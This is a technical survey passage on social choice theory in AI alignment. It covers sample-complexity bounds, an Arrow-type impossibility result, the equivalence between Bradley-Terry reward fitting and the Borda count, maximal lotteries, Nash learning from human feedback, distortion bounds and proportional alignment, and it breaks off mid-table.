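Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, makes sampling part of the problem's definition. Members of a population rank the outcomes of every issue in a set, where each issue has a fixed number of possible outcomes. Each data point records how one randomly chosen person ranks the outcomes of one randomly drawn issue, with more important issues more likely to be drawn. A rule takes a list of these data points and returns a ranking for every issue, including those that nobody in the sample answered.

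The rule can only return outputs from a limited set. For instance, a legislature's decisions have to be compatible with each other, and a language model can only behave in ways that some setting of its parameters produces.

Suppose each issue has two outcomes, yes and no. An output's agreement with the population is the probability that a random person takes the same side as the output on a random issue. If we choose one output before looking at any data, a standard inequality shows that 738 random answers are enough to estimate its agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however large the population is.

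This fails if we use the same answers to choose the output. Suppose the population is evenly divided on each of twenty issues, and one person answers each. The output that copies those twenty answers agrees perfectly with the sample but only 50 per cent with the population. The more flexible the set of permitted outputs, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the permitted outputs include every combination of yes and no. If there are twenty issues and every combination is permitted, the VC dimension is 20. If the issues are spending proposals, and the permitted outputs are those that approve every proposal below some cost limit and reject the rest, it is 1, because no output approves a proposal while rejecting a cheaper one.

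Let V be the VC dimension, ε the largest acceptable error, δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and s the number of sampled answers. Qiu shows that, for some constant c, it is enough to have

s ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample estimates the agreement of every permitted output to within ε. The output with the highest agreement in the sample therefore has agreement in the population within 2ε of the best possible, because the sample may overstate the chosen output's agreement by up to ε and understate the best output's by up to ε. Halving ε requires roughly four times as many answers.

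Requiring a social ordering makes the task easier. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and we can treat each pair as a yes-or-no issue. The VC dimension would be 45 if society could settle every pair separately, but it is 9 if the output has to be a strict ordering. With three responses, for instance, an ordering can combine any answer about a and b with any answer about b and c. Once we add the pair a and c, two of the eight combinations are cycles, so no ordering produces them. In general, a set of pairs allows every combination of answers only if it contains no loop, and with ten responses, a set without a loop has at most nine pairs.

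The bound depends on random sampling, so it gives no protection against an unrepresentative pool of annotators. It also leaves c unspecified, so it shows how the required sample grows but not how many people to hire. Finally, it measures only average agreement, so a figure of 60 per cent could mean that everyone gets their way on 60 per cent of issues, or that the same 60 per cent of people get their way on all of them.

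### Arrow's theorem for samples

Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more outcomes. Because samples can be unlucky, the axioms allow a rule to fail, provided the probability of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows.

- **Probabilistic Pareto efficiency.** Suppose two permitted outputs are identical except that one of them exchanges the positions of x and y on some issue. If everyone prefers x to y, the rule almost never returns the output with y above x.
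- **Probabilistic independence.** If the share of people who prefer x to y is the same in two populations, the rule almost always ranks x and y the same way in both.
- **Probabilistic convergence.** Unless the population is evenly divided between x and y, the rule almost always settles on the same ranking of the pair. This need not be the majority's ranking.

Non-dictatorship needs no separate axiom, because the data don't show who gave which answer, so the rule cannot distinguish between two groups of the same size. If all outputs are permitted, no rule satisfies the three axioms. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with one ordering. No pair of outcomes can then tie, so by convergence the rule settles on a single social ordering for each issue as the sample grows. This gives a functional on preference profiles, with the blocs as individuals, that satisfies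 weak Pareto and independence. By Arrow's theorem, one bloc must then be a dictator, which is impossible because the rule cannot distinguish between blocs of the same size.

More data therefore do not help. The impossibility concerns the ordering that the rule approaches as sampling error disappears.

Qiu's second theorem covers the case where only some outputs are permitted. For two outcomes x and y of an issue, we draw an arrow from x to y if every permitted output that ranks y above x remains permitted when we swap the two. An issue is cyclically privileged if the arrows form a loop through at least three outcomes. If there are arrows from x to y and from y to z, there is also one from x to z, so every pair in a loop has arrows in both directions. We can therefore rearrange the outcomes in a loop in any way, in any permitted output, and get another permitted output. This resembles a free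 triple, but it applies to society's ordering instead of the individuals' orderings.

If at least one issue is cyclically privileged, no rule satisfies the axioms, even when independence and convergence apply only to pairs with arrows in both directions. Conversely, for any pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs a set of outputs that has all those arrows, and perhaps others, and for which some rule satisfies the axioms. It is an open question whether such a rule exists for every set without a loop.

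A restriction on outputs can avoid the impossibility in a rather trivial way, by removing the pairs to which independence and convergence apply. Suppose there is one issue with three outcomes, and society may return any strict ordering except cba. There are arrows from a to b, from b to c and from a to c, but none in the other direction, so there is no loop. Since no pair has arrows both ways, independence and convergence impose no constraint. Only the Pareto condition remains, and choosing the permitted ordering that agrees with the most pairwise preferences satisfies it.

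Such restrictions are nevertheless common. In Qiu's example, a jury may refuse to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. Language models acquire similar tendencies before anyone trains them on human preferences, although these tendencies seldom rule out an output completely.

### What comparisons cannot distinguish

A larger sample reduces random error, but some facts about a population can't be learned no matter how many people answer. A fact is identifiable from a given type of data if any two populations that differ in it would produce different data.

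The simplest failure occurs when nobody compares certain alternatives. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers x to y is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons determine these scores only up to an added constant, and only if they connect all the items. If people compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with computer programs, we could add 100 to every poem's score without changing the model's predictions for the data.

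Even a complete set of pairwise win probabilities does not determine the profile. Suppose half of one population has the ordering abc and half has cba, while half of another has bac and half has cab. Every pair of alternatives splits both populations evenly, but b is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Asking people to choose the best of three would distinguish the two populations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result for people whose utilities follow a normal distribution: pairwise choices cannot show whether those who like one alternative also tend to like another, so the paper uses choices from three.

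Win probabilities can also hide total utility. In the table, each pair of numbers gives a person's utility for x and then for y.

| | Ann | Bob | Carl | Share who prefer x | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (5, 6) | 2/3 | 17 | 16 |
| Second population | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (1, 9) | 2/3 | 13 | 19 |

The comparisons are identical in both populations, but x has the higher total in the first and y in the second. The comparisons miss this difference because an ordering does not show strength of preference.

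If each person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, people who barely prefer x will sometimes choose y, so each person's choices contain some information about the strength of their preference. Averaging over people destroys this information. Suppose three people out of four prefer x to y by 1 unit and the fourth prefers y by 5. The average chance of choosing x is 55 per cent, and y has the higher total utility by 2 units. If all four prefer x by 0.2 units, the average chance is again 55 per cent, but x has the higher total. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem disappears only if the chance of choosing x rises linearly with the difference in utility. They also discuss how much welfare a rule can lose in the worst case because of this missing information.

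### One comparison per person, or two

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) obtain stronger results by making stronger assumptions. They describe each response by a list of d numbers, its features, and each person by a vector θ of d weights, which has length 1. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired combination of features.

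Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Write q for the difference between the features of two responses, scaled to length 1. Take a single person and average q over all possible comparisons, replacing it with zero wherever they would choose the second response. By symmetry, everything cancels except the part that points in the direction of θ, so the average is θ multiplied by a known constant c. Averaging over people as well gives

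average θ = (1/c) × average over all q of (share who choose the first response) × q.

The formula uses only the share for each comparison, so different people can answer different questions. The average θ then gives the average utility of any response, including responses nobody has seen.

This is consistent with the example of Ann, Bob and Carl, which had only one pair of alternatives, because here the developer can see how the shares change across many pairs. The requirement that every θ has length 1 also matters, because it means that Carl can care more than Ann about one difference between responses only if he cares less than she does about another. Like the rescaling in relative utilitarianism, this requirement settles by assumption how one person's utility compares with another's.

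An egalitarian rule depends on how unequal people's utilities are, which one comparison per person cannot show. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2. A rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first response higher, by 4 to 3 if there are two people, but when each person compares the two responses, half prefer each one.

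Asking about other pairs doesn't help, as two populations based on an example by Ge and colleagues show. Responses differ in length and warmth. In the first population, half the people want short responses, half want long ones, and nobody cares about warmth. In the second, half want warm responses, half want cold ones, and nobody cares about length. Any two responses that differ in both respects split either population evenly. Suppose society has to choose between a short response of neutral warmth and a warm response of medium length. The short one divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent, while the warm one does the opposite. An egalitarian would choose the warm response for the first population and the short one for the second, but the comparison data are the same for both.

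Two comparisons per person distinguish the two populations. Each person compares y first with x, which is much shorter and slightly warmer, and then with x′, which is much shorter and slightly colder. In the first population, everyone chooses either both of the shorter responses or neither, while in the second, everyone chooses exactly one. The share for each question is still 50 per cent in both populations, so they can be distinguished only by looking at each person's two answers together.

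Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of θ. Reversing all of a person's tastes reverses all of their answers. From single answers we can therefore learn the average of any quantity that changes sign when tastes are reversed, but not the average of a square, which stays the same. A square is the product of two quantities that change sign, and we can learn the average of such products from two answers by the same person.

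The number of people required depends on what we want to know. The table gives the paper's upper bounds on this number, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Variance" means the averages of the squares and pairwise products of the weights in θ, and "fourth moment" means the average of products of four weights.

| Goal | Comparisons per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of θ | 1 | d/ε² |
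| Variance | 2 | d/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 4 | d²/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 2 | (d + 1)¹⁴/ε² |

An egalitarian rule that penalises variance is therefore practical with two comparisons, at least for moderate d. Two comparisons can also identify finer details of the distribution, but even with only ten features the last bound exceeds 10¹⁴ people, which is far too many to sample. These are upper bounds, so fewer people might be enough. The paper also shows that a single graded comparison, in which people say whether they strongly prefer one response, almost always identifies the distribution, but it gives no sample size for this. All these results require utility to be linear in the features, and real preferences may not be.

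Two answers are useful only if the data show that the same person gave both. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically discard annotators' identities. HelpSteer2 is an exception. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the dataset at first included only the average score from five annotators, but an update includes the individual scores.

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish populations that look the same when asked once. Suppose 50 per cent of people choose x over y. Either half firmly prefer x and half firmly prefer y, or nobody has a view and everyone picks at random. When the question is repeated, no answers change in the first case and about half change in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeating questions and letting people abstain each distinguish some populations that forced choices alone cannot, and that the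 two together distinguish more than either alone.

### Collecting values in practice

These results assume that people see suitable alternatives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers selected three responses to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

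Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and almost all the English responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

Developers usually collect preferences by showing people several responses from such models, so the lack of variety limits what they can learn. If one mourner would like a response that refers to their faith and another would not, but every response shown is secular, developers cannot detect the difference from the mourners' choices. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, on average 15 per cent of sets included at least one traditional response and 30 per cent included at least one survival-oriented response. Asking the model for four responses that represent diverse values raised these figures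 to 60 and 53 per cent. Four standard training methods had great difficulty learning the missing values from conventional data, even when the responses came from 21 different models, and did substantially better with the more varied sets.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and individual annotators judged many sets, so the data allow some analyses that anonymous single comparisons do not. The evidence about the models is limited because another language model classified their responses, and its labels matched the researchers' own in only 80 to 91 per cent of cases. The new method also relies on a model to select which values are diverse enough to show.

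Public consultations can avoid that dependence by letting participants propose alternatives. In June 2023, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe for the public. CIP's report on the exercise, *AI Risk Prioritization*, found that they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, but not to follow them.

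OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document, and that OpenAI made changes where they did not. A random sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate the share who agree with one statement to within a few percentage points. But when people disagree with each other, deciding what the document should say requires an aggregation rule as well as those shares. In this case, OpenAI made the final decision itself.

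## The aggregation rule inside reward-model training

A developer who trains a language model on human comparisons needs an aggregation rule but rarely chooses one explicitly. The rule is a by-product of fitting one set of scores to conflicting answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on comparisons through a reward model, which gives each response x a score r(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers x to y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that maximize the probability of the annotators' choices.

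The developer then adjusts a base model, which can already write text and follow instructions, to maximize the average score of its responses minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the adjustment works perfectly, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score. Small differences in score therefore lead to large differences in behaviour when λ is small.

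Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise. If three annotators choose a over b and two choose b over a, the fitted model describes one person who slightly prefers a and sometimes chooses b by mistake. If the five people actually have different values, the fit still combines their choices into a single set of scores.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

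Suppose there is one prompt and a finite list of responses, all pairs are compared equally often, and every response can have any score. Write P(x, y) for the pairwise win probability, the share of the population that prefers x to y. With unlimited data, the fit minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Changing r(x) affects only the pairs that contain x. For each other response y, the two terms that contain x and y together contribute

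σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y)

to the slope of L, which is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero, so for every x

Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where both sums run over the other responses y. The left side is the Borda score of x. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, though not necessarily its win rate against any particular rival.

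Adding ½ to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of x with itself, turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum runs over all responses z. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, x has a higher fitted score than y exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 article on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech restated it later. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the win probabilities. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF and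 proved that the order stays the same when the fit penalises large scores, which is often necessary to keep the scores finite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the fitting procedure a social welfare functional, and under the assumptions above it is a social welfare functional on preference profiles. It returns the same orderings as the Borda count, so it also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

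### A reversal in the five-person profile

In the earlier profile, three people have the ordering abc and two have bca. The Borda shares are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set r(a) = 0. The fitted scores are then about 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c.

| Pair | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 60% | 42% |
| b preferred to c | 100% | 82% |
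| a preferred to c | 60% | 78% |

For each response, the predicted shares add up to the same total as the actual shares, which is 120 per cent for a. But the fit predicts that most people prefer b to a, which is false, and more data would not correct this error.

If we remove c, the fit has only one pair to match, and a leads b by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Training the language model on these scores amplifies the reversal. With λ = 0.1 and a base model that produces all the available responses equally often, the trained model gives b about 95 per cent of the time when c is in the data, and a about 98 per cent of the time when c is removed.

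Arrow's theorem did not make this unavoidable, because the developer could have used majority rule. The profile is single-peaked on the line a, b, c, and on the domain of such profiles majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when the number of people is odd. Here it ranks a above b above c, and it still ranks a above b when c is removed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

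The "individuals" in such a profile can also be standards of judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues study data in which some annotators judged responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A single reward model fitted to both sets aggregates the two standards by Borda count. They instead estimate a range of possible scores for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement. Using a cautious estimate from this range made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

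### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose people are evenly divided between two wordings of an answer and rank both the same way against every other response. The table gives the fitted scores for four sets of responses, all judged by the same five people.

| Responses compared | a | Each version of b | Each version of c |
|---|---|---|---|
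| a and b | 0 | −0.41 | – |
| a, b and c | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| a, b and two versions of c | 0 | 0.76 | −1.05 |
| a, four versions of b, and c | 0 | −0.08 | −2.50 |

Adding one copy of c to the list more than doubles b's lead over a, while adding three copies of b puts b behind a. The ranking of a and b depends on how often each beats a response chosen at random from the list, with two versions of the same response counted as a tie. Compared with a, b wins 40 percentage points more often against a version of c, but 10 points less often against a version of a or b. So b ranks above a exactly when versions of c make up more than one-fifth of the list.

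Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, ask that adding a near-duplicate should hardly change anyone's score, and that the duplicate should score about the same as the original. The standard fit fails this test. Their remedy gives each response x a weight w(x), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response on the list. The fit then minimises

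−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (κ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where κ is a positive constant that keeps the scores from growing too large. In the last row of the table, the four versions of b would share one response's weight. If a, b and c each represent a third of the space and κ is close to zero, the scores return to 0, 0.31 and −1.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method passes their test as long as similar responses have similar win probabilities. They also tried it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, and adding duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

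The weights remove the effect of accidental copying, but whether b ranks above a still depends on whether c represents more than one-fifth of the response space. c's share depends on how the developer measures distance between texts and which texts count as possible responses, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the annotators' answers about a pair with a single majority label before fitting the scores. This changes the aggregation rule, though it can look like noise removal. Each win probability becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the number of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by this number is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

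In the five-person profile, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so the order is abc. Without a penalty on large scores, fitting would push the scores apart without limit, because a is now labelled the winner in every comparison with b.

Copeland's rule agrees with majority rule whenever majorities produce a strict ordering, and it still returns an ordering when they produce a cycle. To do so, it has to violate independence, and adding duplicates can also change its ranking. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each wins one contest, so all three tie. If we add a second version of b, a wins two contests and ranks first. The rule also counts a 51 per cent majority the same as a unanimous one.

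### From an ordering to a lottery

A language model does not have to give everyone the same response, so the output of aggregation can be a lottery, a probability for each response. Maximal lotteries, the method that Brandl and Brandt's axioms single out, uses the majority margins

M(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(y, x).

A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, the average margin of a response drawn from p over a response drawn from q is at least zero.

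Suppose three people have the ordering abc, two have bca, one has cab and one has cba. Then a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3. To find the maximal lottery, we look for probabilities that break even against each response:

- **Against a**, b loses by 1/7 and c wins by 1/7, so b and c need equal probabilities.
- **Against b**, a wins by 1/7 and c loses by 3/7, so a needs three times the probability of c.

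The lottery is therefore three-fifths a, one-fifth b and one-fifth c, and it also breaks even against c. The Borda count instead puts b first, with 8 points to 7 for a and 6 for c. The lottery gives a the most weight because only c beats a, and c loses heavily to b.

If one response beats every other by a majority, as a does in the five-person profile, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact duplicate of a response can only split that response's probability between the copies, but with near-duplicates, even a tiny majority preference for one wording can move all of their shared probability to it.

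*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies this idea to a whole language model. The developer fits a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, rather than a model that scores each response separately. The language model then trains against versions of itself to produce responses that people prefer to the opponent's. Training approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. With one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for leaving the base model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives preference cycles as the reason for the approach, because a model with one score per response can predict only transitive preferences.

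Lotteries have a defect of their own, since moving an alternative up in one person's ordering can lower its probability. Suppose the person with the ordering cba moves a up one place and now has cab. Then a beats b by 5 to 2, which makes b a weaker rival to c. The probability of c rises from 20 to 43 per cent, and that of a falls from 60 to 43 per cent. Under the Borda count, the same change moves a from second place to first.

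### How much welfare each method can lose

Comparisons do not identify which response has the highest average utility, but some methods lose less average utility than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the achievable average utility.

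They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person with utility function u chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The positive number β is the same for everyone and determines how reliably choices follow utilities. The bounds use the quantity

d = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

and they hold in the limit of unlimited data:

- If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below d for every number of responses.
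- Maximal lotteries guarantee d, so no method does better in the worst case.
- The Borda count guarantees d². Its distortion is always worse than d in some cases, and for large β it is at least about β, or twice d.

The table evaluates the formulas for three levels of reliability.

| Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | β | Guarantee of maximal lotteries (d) | Guarantee of the Borda count (d²) |
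|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable choices make the guarantees worse, because occasional "mistakes" are the only sign that a person barely prefers one response to another.

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. For positive arguments, the curve σ bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope ¼, and above the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at β, which has slope ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. These two lines imply that, for any x and y,

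P(x, y) − ½ ≤ β(¼U(x) − ℓU(y)).

Averaging extends the same inequality to lotteries. Let x be the maximal lottery and y the response with the highest average utility. Since y cannot beat the lottery on average, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most ¼/ℓ, which equals d.

An example shows why one comparison per person cannot do much better. Suppose β = 4.60. About 19 per cent of people have utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, while the others have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. In every pair, each response is chosen half the time, so the comparisons don't distinguish a from the other responses. But a has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for any other response, a ratio of 2.3. A method that uses only these comparisons has to guess, and with a long list of responses it will almost always miss a.

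The results for RLHF get worse when the trained model has to stay close to the base model. The numbers below follow the pattern of a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with β = 4.60.

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 968 people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose almost every comparison in the data involves c, but the base model almost never produces c. Response b wins 4.1 per cent of its comparisons with c and a wins 4.0 per cent, so b gets a slightly higher score. The trained model can't move far enough from the base model to produce c often, so it mostly produces a or b, and with a weak enough penalty it nearly always produces b. But a would win 69 per cent of direct comparisons with b, and its average utility is six times as high. Nash learning compares the responses the model can produce, so it selects a.

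Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β in cases like this, while Nash learning still guarantees d. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. They apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley-Terry fit to users' choices. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

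Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by showing that the exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base model produces. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme scores, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is more reassuring for a developer who collects comparisons of the base model's own responses than for one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

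All these guarantees concern the population average, so a method can meet them while serving some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the lottery depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their algorithm achieves the guarantee d for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the model is allowed to produce it reliably, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test shows the gain from varying the lottery by group, but it is weak evidence about open-ended conversation.

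### Proportional alignment

An aggregation rule can have aims other than maximising average utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a near-tie in which 50.1 per cent of people prefer x to y and the rest prefer y. Both RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning would then always produce x, but if 0.2 per cent of people switched from x to y, both would always produce y.

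They propose population-proportional alignment, which requires that

probability of x ≥ α × share of people whose favourite is x

for every response x, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the profile. If α = 1, the probabilities must match the shares exactly. A second condition limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting. The limit rises with the group's size, and only a group that contains everyone can make its favourite certain.

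Choosing a random person's favourite meets both conditions in their strongest form, but pairwise win probabilities do not always determine what share of people ranks each option first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the data and construct a lottery from those.

Pairwise preference data sometimes determine exactly what share of people have each option as their favourite. In the five-person profile, 60 per cent prefer a to b, so at most 60 per cent can have a as their favourite. Similarly, b's share is at most 40 per cent, because only 40 per cent prefer b to a, and c's is zero, because nobody prefers c to b. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so they are exactly 60, 40 and 0. A proportional lottery therefore selects a with 60 per cent probability and b with 40 per cent.

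A proportional rule protects minorities that the other rules ignore. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users prefer this and there are only two possible answers, the Borda count and maximal lotteries both always select the answer without the grant. Under a proportional rule, the chatbot mentions the grant a fifth of the time. Low-income students would still usually not see it, and an answer that depended on the user's income would serve both groups better.

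Proportionality also depends only on first choices. In the five-person profile, the two people with bca get their last choice 60 per cent of the time, although b is everyone's first or second choice. And if 5 per cent of people favour a false or dangerous answer, it must appear with probability at least α times 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues describe a gradual shift from proportional probabilities towards the majority winner, but the developer has to decide how far to shift.

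### Compromise or majority

The case for the Borda count is that it rewards broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues say it favours a response that does consistently well over one with narrower majority support, and ranks polarising responses lower. The usual objection is that it favours bland responses. A joke that half the annotators love and half dislike can lose to one that everybody finds mildly amusing, so a model trained this way may never write very funny jokes.

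Majority consistency requires choosing the response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, whenever there is one. Three people who prefer a to b therefore prevail over two who do not, however much the two dislike a. The advantage of this requirement is stability, because a majority winner still beats its remaining rivals if the developer removes one of them or adds reworded copies, while under the Borda count either change can change the winner.

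Stability matters more here than in an election, where the candidates are few and known. Broad acceptability has meaning only relative to a list of alternatives, and in reward-model training the list is whatever a language model happened to generate. In the five-person profile, b counts as the better compromise only if versions of c make up more than a fifth of that list, a share that annotators don't control. A developer who wants compromise would have a better case for the Borda count after deliberately choosing a varied list and removing or down-weighting duplicates.

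Maximal lotteries have the better welfare guarantees, but these are worst-case guarantees. In the five-person profile, b has the higher total utility if the two people who prefer it care, on average, more than 1.5 times as much about the choice as the three who prefer a.

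## Rankings limited to what a model can represent

So far, the fit could give each response any score. A real reward model calculates scores from a response's features, so a change that raises one response's score also changes the scores of others. The model therefore cannot represent some social orderings, whatever people prefer.

### Domain and range

A functional has a domain D and a range, which is the set of social orderings it returns. Assuming that people care only about certain features restricts the domain, and using a reward model that scores responses only on those features restricts the range. A developer can impose either restriction without the other.

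Restricting the domain can help satisfy Arrow's conditions, but restricting the range cannot. If every functional on D that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator, that includes the functionals that return only some orderings. Restricting outputs avoided impossibility in Qiu's theorem only because the axioms also became weaker.

A small range can even rule out weak Pareto. If everyone has the same strict ordering, weak Pareto requires society to adopt it, which is impossible if the model cannot represent that ordering.

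### Linear social choice

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study linear social choice, a model that Luise Ge and colleagues introduced in 2024. As in the results on one or two comparisons per person, people rank responses by weighted sums of features. We can treat a response's features as the coordinates of a point. The reward model must also use a weighted sum, so the same restriction applies to the domain and the range. Halpern and colleagues note that this describes a reward model built by training only a final layer on features from a pretrained language model.

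With two features, a person's weights can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and only the arrow's direction affects the ordering. As the arrow turns through a full circle, each pair of responses swaps places twice, when the arrow is perpendicular to the line through them. Four responses form six pairs, so there are twelve swaps. If no two of the six connecting lines are parallel, the swaps happen at different directions and divide the circle into twelve arcs, each with its own strict ordering, so people can hold 12 of the 24 strict orderings. Under the same condition, m responses allow m(m − 1) strict orderings, so ten responses allow 90 out of 3,628,800.

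This restriction still allows all six orderings of any three responses that do not lie on a line, because those responses have six arcs, one for each ordering. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the responses are a = (3, 0), b = (0, 3), c = (0, 0) and d = (1, 1). The score of d is always the average of the other three scores, so d is never first or last in a strict ordering, which excludes exactly 12 of the 24 orderings. People can still order any three of the four responses in every possible way, including the three orderings that make up a majority cycle.

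Every triple is therefore free, which is all that Blau's version of Arrow's theorem requires of the domain. If everyone can hold any weights, a functional on this domain that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

The restricted range causes a further problem. Three people with the weights (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, −3) have the orderings adbc, bdac and cdab. Majority rule and the Borda count both return dabc, with d first because it is everyone's second choice. But no linear score can put d first, because the model cannot rank a compromise above all the alternatives it lies between unless another feature sets the compromise apart. We can therefore require a linear reward model to follow the majority ordering only when it can represent that ordering.

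### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone's ordering is linear, the model can always respect unanimous preferences, since it could copy one person's weights. Ge and colleagues proved that a fitted linear model can still fail to do so. In an example modelled on a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy, four people care only about detail and a fifth only about warmth, so four have the ordering abcd and one has cdba.

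| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 0 | 1.72 |
| b | 2 | 20 | 0.71 |
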